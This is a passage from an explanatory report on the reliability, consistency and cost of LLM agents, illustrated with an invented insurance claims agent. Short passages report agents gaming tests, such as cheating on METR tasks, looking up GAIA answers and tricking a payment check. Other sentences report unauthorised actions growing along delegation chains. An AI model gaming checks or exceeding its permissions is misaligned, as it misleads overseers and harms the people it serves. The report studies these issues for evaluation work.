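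Overall accuracy can also vary between runs of the same test, by double-digit percentages in temperature-zero experiments cited by Joshi and colleagues. As after a model update, the insurer's failure rate could stay at 3% while individual decisions change, here depending on which server handles the claim.

### Methods for repeatable output, and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. This rules out some of the optimizations that make GPUs fast. Thinking Machines Lab timed a model with 8 billion weights generating 1,000 short texts. The standard server took 26 seconds and the deterministic one took 55, or 42 after the lab improved one component. Later accounts say the deterministic server takes 61.5% longer, using the 42-second time, or about twice as long, using the 55-second time.

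SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, has a deterministic mode that builds on these kernels. In several tests of 50 trials each, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different texts, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the three attention kernels tested, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so that random samples are repeatable too.

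On a shared server, the cost falls on everyone. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, and the server generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and speed fell to 415. The method that Gond and colleagues propose, LLM-42, applies the extra work only to requests that need it:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
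2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size and shape, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If both passes give the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the second pass and continues from there.

The check is relatively quick because a GPU can process a stretch of existing tokens all at once but must generate new ones one after another. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second. When every request needed deterministic output, the server regenerated at most about 11% of tokens. These results come from one model with 8 billion weights.

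Only near-ties are at risk, so checking every token may be wasteful. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that checks only steps where the top scores are close. When the researchers already knew where the texts would diverge, fewer than 2.4 corrections per text were enough. A working system can't know this in advance, so it must check many steps that would have been fine. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that *MarginGate* checked 18.56% of steps on one Llama model.

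Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in 32,640 comparisons using 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computation. This is strong evidence but not a guarantee. If the comparisons were independent, the true rate of changed tokens could still be about one in 11,000 by the rule of three, enough to alter one in eleven texts of 1,000 tokens.

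To reconcile BF16 with FP16 with less computation, Du and colleagues recomputed only the model's final step in 32 bits, and only at near-ties. On mathematics problems, this raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more, so the method is unsuitable for most busy servers.

None of these methods change the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to have fewer near-ties. They measured how much batching changed the gap between the top two scores, and found the value that 99.9% of the changes stayed below. During training they penalised the model whenever the gap was less than twice that value, which allows for the top score falling and the second rising by the full amount. The share of texts that changed between running alone and in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%,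 but accuracy on mathematics problems also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%. The training made near-ties rarer, but the remaining ones were no less likely to change the output, and it did not help on a programming test. They could train only models with up to about half a billion weights, so the effect on larger ones is unknown.

None of these methods guarantees the same text on every machine. Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can still change with the type of GPU or the software version. An insurer that wants to reproduce an output exactly has to keep the same type of GPU and the same software version.

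### Whether outputs should be deterministic

Joshi and colleagues argue that enforcing determinism is the wrong goal. A language model defines a distribution of possible outputs, and a single fixed output shows only one of them. Suppose the invented agent would approve a certain claim in 60% of random samples and deny it in 40%. If it always picks the likelier token when it decides, it approves the claim every time, and the insurer never learns that the case is borderline. They also argue that testing one output per prompt misses rare but dangerous outputs, and that some methods work better because they sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote. They would prefer that developers aim for stable frequencies of different outputs, and for stable meaning, instead of identical text.

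This is a good argument against testing a system once at temperature zero. It is weaker against deterministic computation, which still lets an operator measure how much the outputs vary. With batch-invariant kernels and a different seed for each run, the insurer could sample the same claim 100 times, count the approvals and denials, and later reproduce any of those runs exactly.

Variation from batching is also a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman experiment, rounding could have changed the 103rd token only if the top two candidates were almost tied, yet one appeared 992 times and the other eight. Those frequencies reflect the batches that happened to form on the server and are a poor estimate of the model's probabilities.

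Some tasks need exact repetition, and stable frequencies are not enough for them. Gond and colleagues list evaluations, safety audits and regression tests (reruns of fixed cases after a change). If the insurer rewrites a prompt and the decision on a test claim changes, it needs to know whether the new prompt or a different batch caused the change. Some programming errors also appear only in particular batches, and these are hard to find if engineers can't reproduce them. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits. Most everyday requests don't need it, which favours methods that operators can switch on for selected requests.

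Determinism makes errors repeatable without making them rarer. If the agent in the example misreads the date on a claim, a deterministic server will produce the same wrong denial every time. Repeating the run would no longer reveal errors that used to appear only in some runs, unless the insurer varied the seed. Determinism also guarantees the same output only for identical input, so the agent may decide a claim differently if the customer adds a comma to the form.

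## Consistency over repeated runs, rewordings and long tasks

A failure rate is an average, so it does not show whether the same tasks fail every time. A system with a 90% chance of solving each task has the same expected failure rate as one that always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Running each task once cannot distinguish the two, although only the second system fails on a fixed set of tasks, which its operator could send to people.

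### Measuring repeated success

Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If p is the chance of success on a task, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ,

and the evaluator averages these values over all tasks. Over eight attempts, the first system has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the second has 90%. On pass@8 the order is reversed, with nearly 100% for the first system and still 90% for the second.

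pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a success, such as a programmer who generates eight versions of a program and keeps one that passes the tests. A customer who claims for a burst pipe gets only one decision, so pass^k tells an insurer more about how its agent will treat similar customers. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting such all-of-k figures because averages measure capability.

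Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k when the number of runs is limited. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. Those five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%, whereas squaring the success rate gives 0.8² = 64%. Five runs are too few to estimate pass^8 directly.

Outcome consistency measures how much repeated runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. For each task it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success. This is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is 0.64 for the first system and 1 for the second.

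The insurer in the invented example ran each of its 500 test claims once, so it does not know whether its agent errs at random or fails on the same claims every time. A second run would give it a good idea. If every claim had a 3% chance of error, the agent would make about 15 errors again, but on average less than one would be on a claim that failed the first time. If the agent always failed on particular claims, the same 15 would fail again.

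### The Princeton study

The most detailed measurements come from a peer-reviewed study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, which covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models, run as agents, attempted 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that earlier checks had found free of errors.

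Each agent ran every task five times. Temperature was zero where the provider allowed users to set it, so for those models the variation came from rounding, batching and similar causes. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Software intercepted calls to tools and other services and started a fault in 20% of them. Timeouts were the most common kind, followed by server errors and rate limits.
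- The tools returned the same information in another format. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

The table shows how the researchers turned the results into scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure in repeated runs | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in two runs | 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes |
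| Action order | The edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's | 1 minus edits divided by the length of the longer sequence |
| Resource use | Cost, time and calls across runs | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
| Robustness to rewording, faults and formats | Accuracy with and without the change | The ratio of the two, capped at 1 |

Suppose the invented claims agent opens the policy, reads the receipt and approves the claim. On a second run it reads the receipt first, then opens the policy and approves the claim. Both runs contain the same actions, so the score for action mix is 1. Two of the three actions would have to change to match the first run's order, so the score for order is 0.33.

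The overall reliability score is an average of averages:

trajectory = (action mix + action order) / 2

consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource use) / 3

robustness = (rewording + faults + formats) / 3

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. The total excludes safety, which is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach.

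### What varied between runs

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. One of the models that scored 0.84 solved 79.2% of the tasks, while another solved only 12.9% and was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks each time.

Two mid-ranking models show why consistency matters to users. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time with an outcome consistency of 0.60, and another model was right 54.7% of the time with an outcome consistency of 0.76. Accuracy and outcome consistency together determine the chance of two successes in a row. With five runs per task, that chance is about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 47% for the other model, so GPT-5.5's lower consistency cancelled most of its eight-point lead in accuracy.

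Agents repeated the same types of action more consistently than the same order. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. Order can never score higher than mix on these measures, because any difference in the mix also requires edits to the sequence, so only the size of the gap is informative. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and regard it as a sign of unstable planning. The gap was between 0.07 and 0.23 on GAIA, but there is no benchmark for how large it should be. An insurer may not care in which order its agent reads a receipt and a policy, unless one of the steps is a check that must come before the payment.

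Resource use also varied. Its consistency scores on GAIA ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 26% to 62% of the average. Resource use became less predictable on harder tasks, where Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily from the easiest tasks to the hardest, though the researchers had expected outcomes to vary most on tasks of medium difficulty, where success and failure are both likely.

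### Rewordings and faults

Rewording separated the models more clearly than technical faults did. On GAIA, the scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive model lost about a third of its accuracy when the request looked hastily typed. On tau-bench, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to GAIA's more open-ended tasks. An airline request leads to a small set of possible actions however the customer words it, but a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

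The score for rewording compares only average accuracy, so a high score does not show that decisions stay the same. Rewording, like a model update, can change which claims the system gets wrong without changing the number of errors, and the score would still be a perfect 1.

The paraphrases were not always equivalent to the original questions either. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase printed in the paper mentions both France and Paris, so the agent can skip two steps of reasoning. If this happened often, the scores would understate how much wording matters.

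Tool faults appeared to do little harm, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. Fourteen of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 for faults on GAIA, and the other scored 0.62. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the intercepting software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls. In a task with 20 calls, it would have about a 35% chance of seeing any fault. The faults were also independent, whereas in an outage of the insurer's policy database, every call might fail for an hour.

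On safety, the newest leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach on tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to judge the breaches is a source of error.

### Did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid capability gains produced only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes the models added for the final version of the paper, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

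The conclusion depends on what the score leaves out. The table compares the GAIA results of two Google models released eleven months apart, using figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Action mix | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Action order | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Resource use | 0.65 | 0.73 |
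| Robustness to rewording | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Overall reliability rose by only 0.04. But the newer model made half as many errors, and the chance of two successes in a row on the same task rose from about 44% to 71%. That is a large improvement in reliability in the engineering sense of performing as required without failure. The Princeton score excludes accuracy by design, so it measures only whether behaviour has become steadier apart from the gain in accuracy.

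Rabanser and colleagues accept that their score is not the engineers' measure and call it a "working operationalization". They argue that the classical definition does not yet apply to agents because people have not agreed on what counts as a failure, nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will receive, and its working conditions keep changing. The argument is convincing for a general assistant but weaker for a claims agent, because an insurer can write down its requirements and draw test cases from its own files.

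Outcome consistency, the part that customers notice, makes up only one ninth of the overall score. A third comes from robustness, where most models are already close to the maximum on faults and formats. Trajectory consistency fell from the older Gemini model to the newer one, perhaps because the newer one finds more routes to an answer. Rabanser and colleagues allow users to leave trajectory out where it does not matter. Without it, the overall score rises from 0.77 to 0.83.

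The scores are also not fully separate from accuracy. An agent that is right on 90% of attempts cannot score below 0.64 for outcome consistency, while one that is right on half of them can score zero. Some of the improvement in outcome consistency is therefore an automatic result of higher accuracy. The predictability score also rises with accuracy, as the section on stated confidence explained.

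Temperature settings also complicate comparisons between old and new models. The older models mostly ran at temperature zero. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so these ran at their providers' default settings and may have sampled at random. This could make recent models look less consistent than they would under equal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues warn that users who choose a higher temperature to get better answers may get less consistent behavior from their agents than the study suggests.

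The number of runs affects the scores. A preprint of the study gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, and four readers pointed out the mistake. The corrected formula still favours small samples. With K runs, the expected score for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K,

so an agent that succeeds half the time at random scores 0.2 on average over five runs and 0.33 over three. The published tau-bench accuracies of 82.1%, 79.5% and 71.8% are all possible with three runs of 26 tasks but not with five, which suggests that some results come from fewer runs than the paper states.

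Small differences on tau-bench mean little because the study used only 26 of its tasks. If an agent solves a task in every run instead of failing it in every run, its accuracy rises by almost four percentage points. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. A different scaffold might retry failed steps or check answers, which could change every model's consistency.

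While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the same system and on websites that copied the benchmark, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. They fixed all three problems. An agent that looks up the answer every time would appear both accurate and consistent.

The same model can be much more consistent on some tasks than on others. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on tau-bench. An insurer could not infer from either score how the model handles flood claims.

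The Princeton study includes no model released after May 2026. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka tested 18 models, including some that Princeton did not cover, on routine business tasks. It counted a task as solved only if all five runs succeeded, a measure called pass^5. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%, followed by several GPT and Claude models in the high 40s. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%. The most generous scoring raised the best result only to about 60%, so much of the shortfall probably comes from tasks that the models could not do at all. Toloka sells services for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in results that show a need for them.

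### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring consistency separately from accuracy against the objection that a sufficiently capable system would be consistent anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate system would always give the same result, but consider this irrelevant in practice because today's agents are far from perfect and developers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones.

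The objection also partly applies to imperfect agents, because the possible inconsistency shrinks as accuracy rises. The chance of at least one failure in k attempts is at most k times the average failure rate, so an agent that is 97% accurate must have a pass^8 of at least 76%, and one that is 99.9% accurate must have a pass^8 of at least 99.2%.

These limits apply only to cases like the ones in the test. An agent could get 99.9% of neatly written claims right and still fail when customers write in fragments. Even at 99.9% accuracy, the hypothetical insurer would make ten wrong decisions in a month of 10,000 claims. Unless the errors followed a pattern, it would have to search all 10,000 to find them.

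Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time. For work that other people depend on, they say that how much consistency an agent needs depends on how autonomously it acts. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as a coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its suggestions before using them, but it would be unacceptable if nobody checked its actions.

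### Errors over many steps

Small chances of error add up over the steps of a single task, just as they do over many decisions. If a task has n steps, each succeeds independently with probability s, and any error ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% each,

0.99²⁰ = 0.82.

To succeed on 99% of 20-step tasks, the agent needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/20), or 99.95%, at each step. That allows one error in 2,000 steps instead of one in 100. If the invented claims agent took 20 steps per claim, its 97% accuracy on claims would imply about 99.85% per step.

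Success rates on real tasks are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than this formula predicts. They can be higher because agents can correct their own mistakes. If an agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and overall success rises from 82% to 90%.

Errors may also cluster on difficult cases. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of claims, but the other 10% have illegible documents and each step succeeds only 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the chance of completing all 20 steps correctly is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or 91%, instead of 82%. All the failures are on the claims with illegible documents, so the insurer can look for them there.

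An early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong policy, can also make later mistakes more likely. Long conversations carry a similar risk. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 became argumentative and professed feelings for users during long exchanges. Microsoft responded by limiting how long conversations could run.

Splitting the work among several agents does not remove the problem. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which unauthorised actions became more frequent as chains of delegation grew longer. Some of these hierarchies also completed more tasks, so anyone measuring only completion would have seen an improvement.

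### METR's time horizons

Counting steps is difficult when agents divide the same task in different ways. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. It has agents attempt tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Both are measured in human time, not in how long the agent works.

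The compounding formula predicts how the two horizons should be related. If the chance of a fatal error is the same for every minute of a task, the success rate for a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

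The model's success therefore falls with task length more gradually than a constant rate implies. It fails more often on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest, and less often on very long ones. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

and the two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. Each doubling of the task length then cuts the odds of success by a third. The table shows the task length at which each formula predicts a given success rate.

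| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's form of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and they disagree so widely at 99% that a 50% horizon is not a sound basis for inferring high reliability. For 16-hour tasks the formulas differ in the other direction, with the constant rate predicting 10% success and METR's curve predicting 33%.

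The low ratio could arise even if each individual task had a constant failure rate. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for a model, with a 50% horizon of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes. Each kind follows the constant-rate formula exactly. Together they have a 50% horizon of 118 minutes and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the success rate up at longer lengths.

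Mixed difficulty is therefore one plausible explanation for the ratio of 0.09. Agents may also repair errors during long tasks, or fail short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a misread instruction. The two horizons are not enough to separate these causes, because METR reads both from one fitted curve. Running each task repeatedly would help, because if mixed difficulty is the cause, agents would fail some tasks almost every time and others almost never, as with the second of the two systems that are right 90% of the time.

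The horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is longer when it counts such runs as successes than when it counts them as failures, and METR does not consider the figures robust.

In a hypothetical case, a model attempts 100 eight-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If its success rate fell as slowly with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 50% horizon would be 4, 8 or 16 hours, respectively.

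Dropping the runs assumes that, if the model had worked honestly, it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and nobody knows whether that is true. Someone who wants to know what a model could do might accept that assumption. The insurer could not, because its agent fails whenever it approves a claim by tricking the payment check, even if the customer was owed the money.

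## What reliability costs in computation, time and review

Efficiency is the money, computation and time that a system uses for each task it completes correctly. An operator can often reduce failures by using more of these, such as by running an agent several times, adding a second model to check its work or paying people to review it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how many errors the extra work prevents.

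### The price of a correct result

Providers usually charge for language models by the token, but a low price per token is a poor guide to the price of a correct result. A model with cheap tokens may use more of them, especially if it reasons at length, and it may be wrong more often. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct answer as

cost-of-pass = C/R,

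where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/R of them on average to get a success. A model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs 50 cents per correct answer. One that costs 30 cents and succeeds 90% of the time costs only 33 cents.

Erol and colleagues compared the cost per problem of models from 2024 and early 2025, using a human expert for any problem that a model could not solve for less than the expert would cost. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 350 times as much as GPT-4o mini. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, o1 cost $2.85 and GPT-4o mini cost $14.67, because the expert had to do most of the work with the smaller model.

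The formula assumes that someone can recognise a wrong answer and try again. An agent's own report that it has finished does not show that its answer is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% according to an external check, so its cost per solved task was about 2.3 times its cost per submission.

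The insurer in the invented example may learn of a wrong decision months later, or never. Suppose each run costs $0.20, including tool calls and log storage, and each wrong decision costs $400 in mistaken payments, complaints and corrections. At a 3% error rate, the expected cost per claim is

0.20 + 0.03 × 400 = $12.20.

Errors account for more than 98% of this total. A model with the same accuracy at a tenth of the price would only reduce it to $12.02. An error rate 0.045 percentage points higher would cancel that saving, and a test on 500 claims is far too small to detect such a difference.

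### Voting and repeated errors

In a majority vote, the operator runs the agent an odd number of times, n, and takes the most common decision. If the decision is yes or no and each run errs independently with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability

Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of runs that err, and "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick them. For three runs the formula simplifies to 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.26% when p is 3%. Per claim, the insurer would pay $0.60 for the runs and $1.06 for errors, a total of $1.66. But if every run makes the same errors, the vote prevents none of them and the total rises to $12.60.

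The table shows four invented patterns of error. In all of them, a single run is wrong 3% of the time.

| Pattern of errors | Error rate after a vote of three | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim has a 3% chance of error | 0.26% | $1.66 |
| The agent always fails on 2% of claims and errs at random on about 1% of the rest | 2.03% | $8.72 |
| The agent always fails on the same 3% of claims | 3.00% | $12.60 |
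| The agent errs 60% of the time on 5% of claims and never on the rest | 3.24% | $13.56 |

In the last row, voting adds errors because most runs on the difficult claims are wrong. In the other cases, the vote adds $0.40 per claim, so it saves money if it prevents more than one error in 1,000 claims. The insurer could also run the agent twice and add a third run only when the first two disagree. This gives the same decisions and, if errors are independent, costs about $0.41 per claim instead of $0.60.

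Erol and colleagues found that majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, rarely justified their cost. Their measure includes the cost of another attempt but not the harm done when someone acts on a wrong answer. By that measure, majority voting with independent errors would almost triple the insurer's cost per correct decision, from $0.21 to $0.60, even though it would reduce the total cost per claim by more than $10.

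### How often errors coincide

Repeated runs of the same model are far from independent. In the Princeton study, GPT-5.5 failed 37% of its attempts at GAIA tasks. Its outcome consistency implies that after one failure, a second run on the same task also failed about 66% of the time. One retry would therefore raise its success rate from 63% to about 75%, rather than the 86% expected if the runs were independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 24% of its attempts, but after a failure, a second run failed about 78% of the time. Some tasks were probably beyond these models, so retrying them would not help.

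Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

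Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared characteristics, and also when they were more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked the two.

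Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 problems, and on one problem all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer. A mistake in the key would produce the same pattern, so evaluators should check such problems by hand before counting them as model errors.

### When a checker helps

An AI checker is useful only if it catches the agent's errors, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that it does. In the invented example, a checker that approved every decision would be right 97% of the time but catch no errors. A checker that caught 80% of the errors would prevent up to $9.60 in losses per claim, compared with up to $2.40 for one that caught 20%. If either also flagged 5% of correct decisions, adjusters would have to review about 485 false alarms a month.

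A second copy of the same model, reading the same file, is likely to accept many of the first copy's mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without new information from outside, a single ideal decision maker with the same information can outperform a whole chain of agents. Real models are not ideal, so a second reading can still catch a slip, but a verifier has a clearer advantage when it uses new evidence or another method. For example, a short program could recalculate a payment or look up whether the policy was in force on the date of the accident, and running the tests on computer code gives evidence that another model's opinion does not.

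A different model can help when it makes errors on different claims. Suppose the insurer adds a second model that also errs on 3% of claims, and sends every disagreement to an adjuster. If the two models err independently, both will be wrong on 0.09% of claims. If half of their errors coincide, both will be wrong on 1.5%, and those claims will not reach the adjuster because the models agree.

The insurer can measure this overlap by giving the second model the 15 test claims that the agent got wrong. If the second model also fails on eight of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the overlap runs from about 30% to 75%. This estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming that the two fail independently.

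### Late answers and outages

If the requirement sets a deadline, a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. Suppose the invented insurer promises a decision within a minute, 2% of the agent's runs take longer, and the service is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If these problems are independent of one another and of wrong decisions, the agent performs as required on 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 94.6%, of claims. Its failure rate is therefore 5.4%, compared with 3% when only wrong decisions are counted.

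Voting can make delays more or less common. If the insurer starts three runs at once and waits for all of them, at least one will be late on 5.9% of claims. If it acts as soon as two runs agree, its decision will be late on about 0.1% of claims, apart from the few on which the first two runs disagree. This improvement also depends on the runs being delayed independently, and a busy server can slow all three together.

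Availability is the share of time that a service can handle requests. An availability of 99.5% allows about 3.6 hours of outage in a 30-day month. If the agent needs the model, the policy database and the payment system, and each is independently available 99.5% of the time, all three are available at the same time only 98.5% of the time, which leaves nearly 11 hours a month without service. A backup model from another provider would shorten the outages, but the insurer would have to test it separately.

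Retries can prolong an outage. Suppose a database receives 80 requests a second and can normally handle 100, but a fault reduces its capacity to 60. Twenty requests fail in the first second. If the agents retry them immediately, the database receives 100 requests in the next second and then 120, which is more than it could handle even at full capacity. Jarmak's remedies include limits on how many requests the system admits, random delays before retries and spare capacity reserved for recovery.

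A retry can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. If the payment system sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Jarmak describes a safeguard in which every attempt at the same action carries the same identifier, so the payment system can detect the repeat and return the earlier result.

### Variation between runs and changes in price

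The cost of a task can vary widely between runs, as the Princeton study found on GAIA, but much of this variation cancels out for an operator that runs many tasks. If the costs of the invented agent's runs varied independently with a standard deviation of 60% of the average (close to the highest figure on GAIA), the monthly bill for 10,000 claims would average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $12.

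A storm that brought many difficult claims at once would be a larger budget risk, because the extra costs would not cancel out. The insurer could cap spending on each run, but the cap would probably stop the agent before it reached a decision on the hardest claims, and the insurer would still have to pay for those runs.

Estimates of how fast task prices are falling differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks with the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models with the best combinations of price and performance, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on science questions and twelvefold on competition mathematics. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it was based on only 13 data points, and the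 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. A buyer who always wants the best model therefore pays more each year, even though a fixed level of performance may become cheaper.

A 2026 report by the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that the cost fell by about 66% a quarter when a performance level was new, but by 32% a quarter two years later. The estimate is based on the cheapest model available at each moment. Epoch AI acknowledges that real users save less because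 they do not keep switching to the cheapest model, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports.

By contrast, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen. Three estimates, covering different months, correspond to annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and all three intervals include zero. Zhu withdrew a result about task prices that appeared in the paper's first version. The data contained only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models used in Epoch's estimate.

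Zhu therefore does not contradict the steep falls that the others report, and says the data cannot be used to test Epoch's figure. The evidence for steep falls is strongest for exam questions and much weaker for work done by agents. A buyer also has to switch models to benefit, and each switch requires new tests. In the invented example, a tenfold price cut would save $1,800 a month. If an adjuster charged $10 to check each of 500 test claims, the savings would take almost three months to cover the $5,000 cost of testing.

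### Human review as a limited resource

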